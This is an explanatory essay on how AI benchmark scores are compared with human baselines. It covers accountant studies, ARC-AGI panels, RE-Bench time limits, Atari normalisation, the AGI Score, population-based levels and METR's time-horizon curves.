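Suppose a task has ten steps worth one point each, and any error spoils every later step. Someone who gets each step right 80% of the time, given correct inputs, will average only 36%. At 90% accuracy the average is 59%, and at 99% it is 95%. A modest advantage in accuracy per step therefore becomes a much larger one in the final score. A good accountant who slips early can also end up near zero, and the formula for the lower bound leaves out this source of noise.

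The tasks were designed to defeat models, and they perhaps favoured people over earlier ones such as GPT-4o, which scored close to zero. But the traps mostly test working through files patiently and following instructions exactly, and models have since become extremely good at both. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025. Barton acknowledges that the study ended up testing what models do best. One of the task writers went further, saying that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results."

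Neither the accountants nor the model had colleagues to ask or any knowledge of the company, but accountants normally have both. Someone who closed the same books last month knows which supplier always invoices late and whom to ask about a strange entry. A model that starts each job with only a folder of files loses nothing when experimenters remove colleagues and background knowledge. Equal conditions were reasonable for comparing ability on the tasks, but an employer would learn more from a comparison in which accountants had their usual colleagues and context, and the model had whatever the firm could realistically give it.

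Mercor also has a commercial interest in the subject. Contrary Research says Mercor connects AI laboratories with professionals who help train and test their models, and Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year. In another article, Mercor (2026) describes how Applied Compute trained a model on tasks built by Mercor's experts to see whether it would do better on one of Mercor's benchmarks. Mercor therefore supplies training material, writes the tests and publishes the scores. It benefits if people believe that expert data turns weak models into excellent ones, and if they accept Barton's argument that future benchmarks will take teams of experts to build.

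These doubts do not make the result wrong, and several of them come from Barton. The article states that the results do not mean accountants are replaceable, and Mercor considered not publishing them for fear of their being misinterpreted. But Mercor chose the people, the tasks and the marking scheme. The headline would be much more convincing if someone without a stake in the result repeated the study with accountants recruited another way and tasks chosen because they are common.

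### The average person, the best person and the panel

One set of human results can give several baselines. Mercor's accountants averaged 37%, but the best of them scored about 90%. Someone could also pool the group by taking the best answer to each task. The pooled score would be at least as high as the best individual's, and could be higher because different people do well on different tasks.

ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, shows how far the average person's score can be from what a group can solve between them. The average person who took the test scored 60%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. But every task was solved by at least two people, so the group's combined score was 100%. A system that scored 80% would be well above the average person but well below the group.

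The two figures are easy to reconcile. Suppose ten people try each puzzle, and each has an independent 60% chance of solving it. The probability that at least two succeed is 99.8%, so the panel would solve nearly every puzzle even though each member would be expected to solve only 60%. Real puzzles differ in difficulty, but a panel can still score far higher than its typical member. If the test makers also discard any puzzle that fewer than two people solved, the panel's score is 100% by construction.

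A panel's score is useful for showing that a task is possible. If nobody can solve a puzzle, it may contain an error, and a system's failure on it would mean little. But the score is a peculiar standard for human-level performance, because it rises as more people join the panel. Calling 100% "human performance" and reporting that a system falls short compares one system with the combined successes of many people. A fairer comparison would be between the system and individuals, or between the panel and the pooled answers of several systems.

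The best individual is an unstable baseline too. The top score in a group of 100 will usually be higher than the top score in a group of 12 from the same profession, so "better than the best accountant in our study" is a weaker claim when the study is small. The top scorer also benefits from some luck, and would probably score lower on a second test.

### Time, attempts and money

Changing the time limit can change whether people or AI systems are ahead, because they use time so differently. The best-known example is *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which compared AI agents of that period with more than 60 human experts. It used seven research engineering tasks from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours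 in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent.

The agents made most of their progress early, while people were slower to start but gained more from extra time. Those agents are now far out of date, so the result is weak evidence of whether agents or people would do better today, but it is still a good reason to distrust any comparison made at a single time limit. In 2024, a company and a sceptic could have used the same data to truthfully claim opposite things about whether AI agents outperformed human researchers. Testing at several time limits and publishing the whole curve would have shown readers the point at which people overtook the agents.

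The number of attempts matters for a similar reason. If a system has a 50% chance of completing a task and its attempts are independent, it has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, but only a 0.4% chance of succeeding all eight times. When Benchek and colleagues tested nine models on the full accounting benchmark, the highest share of tasks that any model completed at least once in eight attempts was 21.5%, and the highest share that any model completed all eight times was 2.6%.

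It can be fair to give a system eight attempts and a person one if the system's user can tell which attempt is best. A programmer can often run automatic checks on eight versions of a program and keep one that works, so the best of eight is a realistic result. But a bookkeeper with eight conflicting sets of accounts still has to find out which is right. For dangerous capabilities, McCaslin and colleagues expect the maximum score to be informative alongside the average, because a single harmful answer could have serious consequences.

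People and systems can also be compared by cost. Barton calculates that each point on the checklist cost $0.21 when Claude Opus 5 earned it and $10.35, about 49 times as much, when an accountant did, based on the median US accountant's wage. Asianet Newsable's *AI vs Accountants* mistook the $10.35 for the cost of completing a whole benchmark, which would be implausibly low for work that took up to three hours.

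The 49-fold difference is partly due to the accountants' low scores, because the wage bill covers time spent on points they didn't earn. If they had earned full marks in the same time, the cost per point would have been roughly $3.80, or 18 times the model's. The model would still be far cheaper, but an employer would also have to pay to have its work checked.

Systems tested under the same spending limit can cost very different amounts to run, so a reader who sees only the limit may wrongly assume that they cost the same. In Mercor's tests with a $50 limit per run, Claude Fable 5 used about $32 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 about $5, yet their scores were within four percentage points of each other.

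Readers can also easily mistake spending for a cause of failure. Benchek and colleagues found that a higher spending cap raised scores, but that under any given cap, models did worse on the tasks where they spent more, probably because hard tasks cost more and are also more likely to go wrong. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern across groups reverses within them. Measuring the effect of extra money requires running the same tasks again under a different cap.

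### Getting the best from a system

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, effort settings and software to draw out a system's best performance. People also need pay, time and clear instructions to perform at their best. If either the people or the system are poorly elicited, the comparison unfairly favors the other.

A model's name only partly describes what someone tested. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's identity, such as its version and any extra training, from the context in which it operates. That context includes the settings, the tools and the limit on how much computation the system can use.

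Much of that context comes from the harness, the software that passes tasks to a model, runs its tools and manages what it can see as it works. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to ARC-AGI-2. People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which doesn't favour any company's models, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

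The foundation published both figures on the same day, so the 37-point difference isn't progress over time. The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and the foundation uses it that way. The higher score is more relevant to what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's own tools. Neither is the only correct figure to compare with people's 100%. A critic could say that the special harness does part of the task for the model, and a defender could reply that people also bring their own habits and techniques to a test. Anyone who reports that Astra matches people on ARC-AGI-3 should at least name the harness, because Astra solves less than two thirds of the test with the other one.

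Companies have an incentive to show their models at their best, but academic studies often test models that are weaker than the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models between 2022 and April 2026. It compared the models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of ability on which GPT-5 scores 150. In the median paper, the models were 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of testing, which is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap has been growing by about four points a year.

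The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text was examined gave the date of testing, so most of the dates are estimates. For the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was just 3.52 points. The estimated dates may exaggerate the gap, or researchers who record dates may also be more careful to test recent models, but the gap has the same direction either way.

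Settings were even harder to establish. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before answering, which can make a large difference to the result, but only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models disclosed whether this feature was on. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, so a doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not realise that the researchers tested a small, cheap model without any tools.

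Gringras and Salahshoor caution that how far a tested model lags behind the best one doesn't show how wrong a study's conclusions are. They didn't repeat any of the studies, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a newer model. To make such papers easier to interpret, they propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI.

A study's age matters more when the model lost to humans than when it won. If a model from 2024 outperformed a well-chosen sample of accountants under fair conditions, the release of better models doesn't weaken that result. If it lost, the study establishes only that this model, with those settings, was not good enough. Such a result can become outdated quickly. On Barton's tasks, the best models went from scoring below the average accountant to scoring full marks in about 18 months.

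## Turning scores into a human level

A fair test gives one score for the system and a set of scores for the people. Someone has to turn these into a claim such as "better than the average professional", and the formula they choose can determine whether the system seems ahead of people or behind them.

Suppose ten professionals take a test marked out of 100. They score 20, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55, 65, 75 and 85, an average of 50. The pass mark is 70, and random guessing earns 10 points, which is the floor. An AI system scores 60.

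| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 60 is below 70 | Fail |
| Percentile | 7 of the 10 people scored lower | 70th |
| Ratio to the human average | 60 / 50 | 120% |
| Ratio to the best person | 60 / 85 | 71% |
| Normalised score | (60 − 10) / (50 − 10) | 125% |
| Win rate on total scores | 7 wins in 10 comparisons | 70% |
| Difficulty level among the ten | −log₁₀(3/10), as 3 of the 10 people reached 60 | 0.5 |

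A company could correctly announce that the system performs at 125% of human level, and a critic could correctly reply that it failed the exam.

### Pass marks and percentiles

A pass mark reduces a score to yes or no, which is enough for a yes-or-no decision. But it hides how far the system was from passing and how many people pass. Eight of the ten professionals failed this test too, so a headline saying AI fails the professional exam would mislead anyone who assumes professionals pass it.

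Pass marks can also make steady progress look sudden. If the pass mark is 70, a system that improves from 20 points to 69 still fails, and the next point looks like a breakthrough. Luck matters too when scores are near the pass mark. A system whose scores average 60 points, with a standard deviation of 10 between runs, passes about 16% of the time.

A percentile shows what share of people the system outscored, but not by how much. Any score from 56 to 64 would put the system at the 70th percentile, because nobody scored between 55 and 65, but a score of 66 would put it at the 80th. One advantage of ignoring these distances is that the percentile doesn't depend on how the examiners award points. If they squared every score, the system would still be at the 70th percentile, but its score would rise from 120% to 125% of the human average.

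With only ten people, the percentile is also very uncertain. When a system beats *k* of *n* people, the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% range for the share of the whole profession that it would beat:

(*k* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84)

For seven out of ten, the range is from about the 40th percentile to the 89th. The test therefore can't establish that the system is better than the median professional, let alone better than 70% of them.

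### Ratios and normalised scores

Dividing the system's score by the human average shows the size of the gap between them, which a percentile does not. But random guessing would score 10 points on this test, or 20% of the human average, so the raw ratio overstates the ability of weak systems.

A normalised score removes the points that anyone could get by guessing:

(system − floor) / (human − floor)

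Random guessing now counts as 0% and the average professional as 100%. Raising the floor exaggerates a system's distance from the human average, whether the system is above or below it. If the questions were easier to guess and the floor were 25, our system's normalised score would be 140% instead of 125%. A system that scored 40, below the human average, would drop from 75% to 60%.

The human average is uncertain too. A 95% confidence interval based on these ten people runs from about 35 to 65, so the system's normalised score could be anywhere from 92% to 197%, which makes the figure of 125% much less precise than it looks.

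Neither ratio shows how much people differ. If all ten professionals had scored between 48 and 52, their average would still be 50 and the system would still be at 125%, but it would have beaten everyone. Ratios also make differences near the top of a scale look smaller. If people average 95 and a system scores 98, it is at 103% of the human average, which sounds like a small improvement, but it makes 60% fewer errors, which could matter a lot to a pharmacist.

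### Win rates

A win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which judges prefer the system's work to a person's. It suits work such as essays or designs, where judges find it easier to pick the better of two pieces than to score each one.

A win rate differs from a percentile because judges usually compare one piece of work at a time, while a percentile compares overall scores. Suppose every expert's work is worth 8 in 60% of cases and 2 in the other 40%, and the system's work is always worth 6. The system beats only the 2s, so it wins 40% of comparisons. Yet each expert averages 5.6, so the system has a higher average than all of them.

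A system can also win most comparisons while having a lower average than any expert. If the experts' work were always worth 6, and the system's were worth 8 in 60% of cases and 2 in the rest, the system would win 60% of comparisons but average 5.6.

Whether the average or the win rate matters more depends on how people will use the system. In the first example, a client who can see both pieces of work and keep the better one would choose the expert's 60% of the time. A client who has to choose before seeing the work would get better work on average from the system, and would never receive work that scored a 2.

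Win rates also don't measure the margin of victory. Against the same experts, a system whose work was always worth 3 would win 40% of comparisons. Improving its work to 7 would leave the win rate at 40%, but a further improvement to 9 would raise it to 100%.

The score also depends on how ties are counted. A system that exactly matched the experts' work would tie every comparison, so its win rate would be 0% if only wins counted, 50% if ties counted as half a win, and 100% under the "wins or ties" rule that OpenAI uses for its GDPval results.

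### Atari and the games tester

Research on Atari video games shows how much a normalised score depends on the person at 100%. In 2015, DeepMind researchers presented the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned 49 games from the screen image and the score, and compared it with a professional games tester. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula:

100 × (DQN score − random score) / (tester score − random score)

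Some adjustment like this was necessary because points mean different things in different games. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), which still uses the 2015 tester as its standard, lists the reference scores. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the tester 30.5. In Private Eye, the tester scores about 69,571. In Pong, where the score is the winning margin, random play loses by 20.7 points on average and the tester wins by 14.6. Dividing a program's score by the tester's would give 0% for a program that broke even at Pong, even though it would be 59% of the way from random play to the tester.

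Even after normalising, some games allow much higher scores than others. A game of Pong ends at 21 points, so even a perfect player can't exceed 118%. In Breakout, a score of 290 is already about 1,000%. When researchers average across games, the games that allow very high scores can dominate the result.

The tester was also a weak standard for claims of superhuman play. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, looked up the human world records for 58 games. On the usual scale, with the tester at 100%, the median record was 4,400% and the mean was 99,300%. They call the tester's scores a "beginner" baseline, although the tester was a professional.

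They then set 100% at the world record instead of the tester's score. Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, had a median of about 200% on the tester's scale, which seems clearly superhuman. On the new scale its median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games. The median fell because the world record is a much higher human standard than the tester's score.

This comparison was partly unfair to Rainbow, because its games stopped after 30 minutes while record holders had played for hours. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, which lowered its median to 2.6%. Removing the time limit then raised the median only to 2.8%, so the limit explains little of the gap in a typical game. Their improved agent, Rainbow-IQN, reached a median of 3.1% and beat four records.

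But a score of 4.2% doesn't mean that Rainbow played badly by ordinary standards. If the median record is 4,400% of the tester's level, the tester would score only about 2% on the record scale. A world record is the best result from a very large number of attempts, so it is the right standard for claiming that an AI is better than any human, but a poor one for claiming that it is as good as a typical player. The tester isn't a much better standard for the second claim, because the tester is only one person.

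Changing the human at 100% can even reverse the order of two systems. Suppose that random play scores zero in both of these invented games:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 (tester 10, record 1,000) | 200 | 50 |
| Game 2 (tester 100, record 200) | 50 | 180 |
| Average with the tester at 100% | 1,025% | 340% |
| Average with the record at 100% | 22.5% | 47.5% |

With the same raw scores, Agent A is three times as good as Agent B on the first scale but half as good on the second. Game 1 has far more weight in the first average, which uses the tester's weak score, than in the second, which uses the game's record.

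Other researchers adopted the new standard. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argued that beating the tester's scores in all 57 games of a standard set did not make an agent superhuman, and recommended counting the world records it broke instead. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) kept the old formula but replaced the tester's score with the world record. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reported an agent with a mean score of 10,077% on the tester's scale, or roughly a hundred times the tester's level, but the agent beat the human record in only 24 of the 57 games.

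### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Atari researchers wanted one number to summarize performance across a few dozen games. People who want to measure general intelligence face the same problem with far more varied tasks. Three recent proposals try to solve it with a common scale.

In Google DeepMind's proposal, as Burnell and colleagues describe it, evaluators would give an AI system and a broad sample of adults the same tests of ten mental abilities, then report the system's percentile on each. The percentiles aren't combined into a single number, so a strength in one ability can't offset a weakness in another.

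A profile still involves some averaging, because each ability covers several tests and someone has to combine them. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a statistical model that allows for the difficulty of each question might be more reliable than adding up the results. Two teams that combined the same tests differently could report different percentiles for the same system.

They also suggest how to read a profile. A system below the median on any ability would probably struggle in some real situations. One above the median on all ten abilities would match at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone. They consider requiring the system to equal the best person in the sample on every ability, but note that the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

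These readings are a little too generous. A system that beats exactly half of people on each ability beats fewer than half on all ten at once, just as few people are above the median on everything. If the abilities were unrelated, a system at the 99th percentile on each would beat about 90% of people on all ten, and the other 10% would be better than it at something. Because the abilities are related, the real figure would be higher, but evaluators can't calculate it from ten separate percentiles. They could find it by counting the people the system beats on every ability.

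Any faults in the tests also affect the percentiles. For example, if a system can search the internet during a test of historical memory, the test measures its ability to search. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same tools, which makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory. They want private questions that aren't in any system's training data, and independent checks of the results. They also say that existing tests leave large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). The paper profiles only hypothetical systems, so for now it offers a plan for measuring progress.

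### What 50% on the AGI Score means

The AGI Score, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), does produce a single number. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The score covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence based on more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a score of 100% counts as AGI.

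| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The score is criterion-referenced, meaning that a system earns points for doing specified tasks, regardless of how many people can do them. A total of 50% means the system earned half of the points under these weights. It could have full marks for five abilities and none for the other five, or half marks for all ten.

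The score isn't a percentile, so a total of 50% doesn't mean that the system outperforms half of all adults. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing efforts of this kind for lacking robust comparisons with people. Hendrycks and colleagues describe 100% as the level of a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, so an ordinary well-educated adult might well score less.

A score of 50% also doesn't mean that the system could do half of all jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues leave specialised professional skills out of the test and say that the score doesn't directly predict automation. A system's effect on an occupation depends on whether it has the specific abilities required, so a system with a modest total could transform some occupations and one with a high total could still be useless in others.

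A score of 50% also doesn't mean that AI is halfway to AGI in time. GPT-5 scored 57, up 30 points from GPT-4's 27, but three of the ten abilities added nothing to that gain: memory storage, memory retrieval and speed. Reading and writing, together with mathematics, added ten points and are now at their maximum scores. The remaining points would have to come from other abilities, and the score gives no evidence that they would be as easy to gain.

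The total also depends on the weights. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would fall from 57% to 51%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total "could be misleading". In their example, a system scores 90% overall but has a kind of amnesia because it can't store new memories. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

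Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the adding itself. An ordinary average assumes that a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another, and he argues that a system with no long-term memory can't be general however good its mathematics is. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages, where *s* is the score for an ability and *r* sets how heavily a weakness counts:

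(average of *s*^*r* across the ten abilities)^(1/*r*)

When *r* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *r* falls, low scores pull the result down more. The result is the geometric mean when *r* is 0 (a case that needs its own formula) and the harmonic mean when *r* is −1. By Fourati's calculations, GPT-5 scores 58% on the ordinary average (a point more than in the table above), 16% on the geometric mean and 0% on the harmonic mean. He proposes averaging the results for all values of *r* between −1 and 1, which gives 24%.

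The objection is a good one, but the new figures depend heavily on an arbitrary choice. A geometric mean is zero whenever one score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million. If he had used one in a thousand, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 31% instead of 16%.

He also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, the set of visual puzzles, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the 24% figure, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence, and a harder set of puzzles would have favoured an even lower figure.

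How far strengths can compensate for weaknesses is partly a practical question. Developers work around a model's poor long-term memory by giving it huge amounts of text at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If they are right, the workaround is adequate for a task that takes an afternoon but not for one that takes a month, so no single value of *r* would suit both.

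### A scale based on the world's population

Romero and colleagues, who want to compare AI systems with everyone alive, measure the difficulty of a question by how few people could answer it:

*L* = −log_B(*p*)

Here *p* is the share of the world's population that would succeed, *B* is the base of the logarithm and *L* is the level. With a base of 10, a question is at level 1 if one person in 10 can answer it, level 2 if one in 100 can and level 3 if one in 1,000 can.

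In the ten-person example, reaching 60 is level 0.5 within the profession. If one in 1,000 people worldwide belonged to the profession and nobody outside it could score 60, reaching 60 would be level 3.5 among everyone in the world.

Because *p* comes from a language model's estimates, the scale is only as accurate as those estimates. In one check, five models predicted a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as one country's pupils. Their average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, 9 to 11 points on PISA, and 12 to 16 points on TIMSS.

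A subgroup's results are already a reasonable guess at everyone's, so those errors should be compared with the error from using the subgroup's results unadjusted. On ICAR, that error averages about 7 points, and the language models roughly halved it. On TIMSS, it was about 13 points, and two of the five models did slightly better while three did worse. All five were worse than the unadjusted results at telling which questions were harder. Their estimated success rates had correlations of 0.53 to 0.71 with the actual rates, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted results. The averages may not cover exactly the same questions, but they give little reason to think that the models helped on TIMSS.

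The TIMSS errors also follow a pattern. In one group of countries, which included the United States, England and Australia, the correlation was about 0.59. In another, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, so the estimates gave almost no indication of which questions were hard. Romero and colleagues therefore argue that the method fails predictably, as cultural distance from the models' training data grows. Even if they are right, a scale for everyone alive has to work outside the English-speaking countries where the method works best, since most of the world's population lives elsewhere.

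The high levels, where experts would stand apart from everyone else, also have the least evidence behind them. Telling level 3 from level 4 means distinguishing a success rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, a difference of 0.09 percentage points, but the smallest average error in the checks was 3 points. Errors may be smaller on questions that hardly anyone can answer, but general tests for schoolchildren and volunteers contain few such questions.

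The method also needs a common unit for different abilities. The researchers began with an existing scheme in which a language model rates each question from 0 to 5 on 18 kinds of demand, on the assumption that each step up makes success ten times rarer. But they estimated that one step made success about 32 times rarer for volume (how long the task takes a competent person) and only 1.3 times rarer for spatial reasoning. For social cognition, questions with higher ratings even appeared easier, probably because there were so few of them. Without recalibration, a system at level 3 in two abilities could be doing something very rare in one and ordinary in the other. Romero and colleagues propose correcting this by giving each ability its own base, the factor by which each step makes success rarer.

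They also acknowledge that the world's population includes babies and people with dementia, so "human level" is a lower bar than the level of healthy, educated adults. They reply that the population only sets the units, much as the size of the Earth once set the length of the metre. Once the scale exists, anyone can place graduates or nurses on it and compare a system with them. This is a reasonable answer if the estimates are accurate, but someone still has to measure how well each of those groups performs.

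### Differences, ratios and rank order

The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished several kinds of scale in 1946. Finishing positions in a race give only rank order. Celsius temperatures give an order and meaningful differences, but not meaningful ratios, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. Lengths have meaningful ratios too, because zero means no length.

Test scores rarely fit neatly into this scheme. Going from 40 to 50 points is the same improvement as going from 80 to 90 only if every point represents the same amount of ability, but the last few points are often the hardest to get. Normalising a score moves the zero to the floor, which accounts for guessing but doesn't make each point represent the same amount of ability.

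Romero and colleagues claim that ratios between their levels are meaningful. This is true for rarity. With a base of 10, answering a level-4 question is as rare as answering two unrelated level-2 questions, since one in 100 times one in 100 is one in 10,000. But someone who can answer a level-4 question doesn't necessarily have twice the ability of someone at level 2.

| Measure | Rank order | Differences | Ratios |
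|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | Only passes above fails | No | No |
| Percentile | Yes, within one group of people | In the share of people beaten, not in ability | No |
| Ratio to the human average | Yes, on one test | Only if all points are worth the same | Only if zero also means no ability |
| Normalised score | Yes, on one test; averages across tests can change order with the human standard | Only if all points are worth the same | Only for distance above the floor, with equal points |
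| Win rate | By how often each system beats the same people, which can differ from average quality | In how often it wins, not by how much | In how often it wins, not in quality |
| Cognitive profile | Yes, within each ability | In the share of people beaten on that ability | No |
| AGI Score | Yes, under the chosen weights | In points earned, not in progress towards AGI | No |
| Population level *L* | Yes, if the estimates of *p* are sound | Yes, as how many times rarer success becomes | For rarity, not for ability |

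## Reading claims stated in hours of human work

METR, the organisation behind RE-Bench, states AI capability in hours of human work, which are easier to compare than test scores. An eight-hour task takes twice as long as a four-hour one, but a score of 80 rarely means twice the ability of a score of 40. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. In December 2025, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours and 49 minutes. That figure describes how long the tasks take a person, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for nearly five hours.

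### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, all marked by software and mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

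Skilled people were timed doing most of the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which for two people is the square root of the product of their times. If one person took an hour and the other took four, the task counts as two hours. An ordinary average would give two and a half hours, because a slow person affects it more.

An AI model then attempts each task about eight times. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

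*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

*P* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *P* is one half. A computer finds the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed successes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

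METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve, at the task length where it passes through 80%, rather than measuring it separately. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so changing its shape at one end also moves the other. A model that gets better at very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon, as one of the method's main developers explains in a note for METR (2026).

### What five hours meant for Claude Opus 4.5

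METR's original estimates for Opus 4.5 were 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, and these two points determine the whole curve. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Task length doubles 3.42 times between 27 and 289 minutes, so the slope *b* is 1.386 divided by 3.42, or about 0.41.

With that slope, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. The odds are even at 289 minutes, so they are 2 to 3 at twice that length, a success rate of 40%. The formula gives about 85% for tasks that take a person 15 minutes and 43% for tasks that take eight hours, so the model would fail some short tasks and complete many long ones. Its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at five hours.

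The figure is the time a person would need for the task, not the time the model takes. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, according to the FAQ in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A long stretch of easy work also doesn't count as a long task. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

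A five-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a manager can hand over every task shorter than five hours. In its note, METR points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that horizons vary enormously between fields. On tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on its software tasks.

Like the imagined accounting systems that scored 50 out of 100, a system with a 50% success rate could be erratic, succeeding on about half its attempts at any task, or a specialist, always succeeding on half the tasks and always failing on the rest. METR's data fall between the two. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

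The difference is large for anyone who needs repeated success. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for Opus 4.5, it would have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row on tasks of about 17 minutes. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites fits to METR's data in which requiring four successes divided the 50% horizon by only 2.3, on average across models. At that ratio, Opus 4.5's horizon for four successes would be about two hours. Models are therefore more like the specialist than the curve alone suggests.

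METR also gave a 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of 228 tasks and estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval of about 3 to 12 hours. In March, METR corrected a statistical error that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by flattening their curves. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which tracks METR's data, puts the corrected figure at about 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The estimate has hardly changed, but it is still more honest to read it as between three and ten hours than as 4 hours 49 minutes.

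### The constant-hazard model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. If an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task contains, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

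The chance of success on a task of length *t* is 0.5^(*t*/*h*), where *h*, the 50% horizon, is the only number to fit. The 80% horizon is then always ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. (Three stretches of work with an 80% chance each give a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of completing all three.) Under this formula, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 would be 93 minutes instead of 27.

| Length of task for a person | Success on METR's curve | Success with a constant hazard |
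|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 3% |

When Ord wrote, the best model in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them, about 0.25, is close to the 0.32 implied by a constant hazard rate, given the noise. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is only 0.09, so on METR's curve, it fails more short tasks and completes more long ones than it would under a constant hazard rate.

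One explanation is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that has worked for several hours without failing has usually understood the problem. Ord adopted this view in 2026, writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" (quoted in Zhao). Another possible explanation, which Ord had already noted in a footnote to the original paper, is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length.

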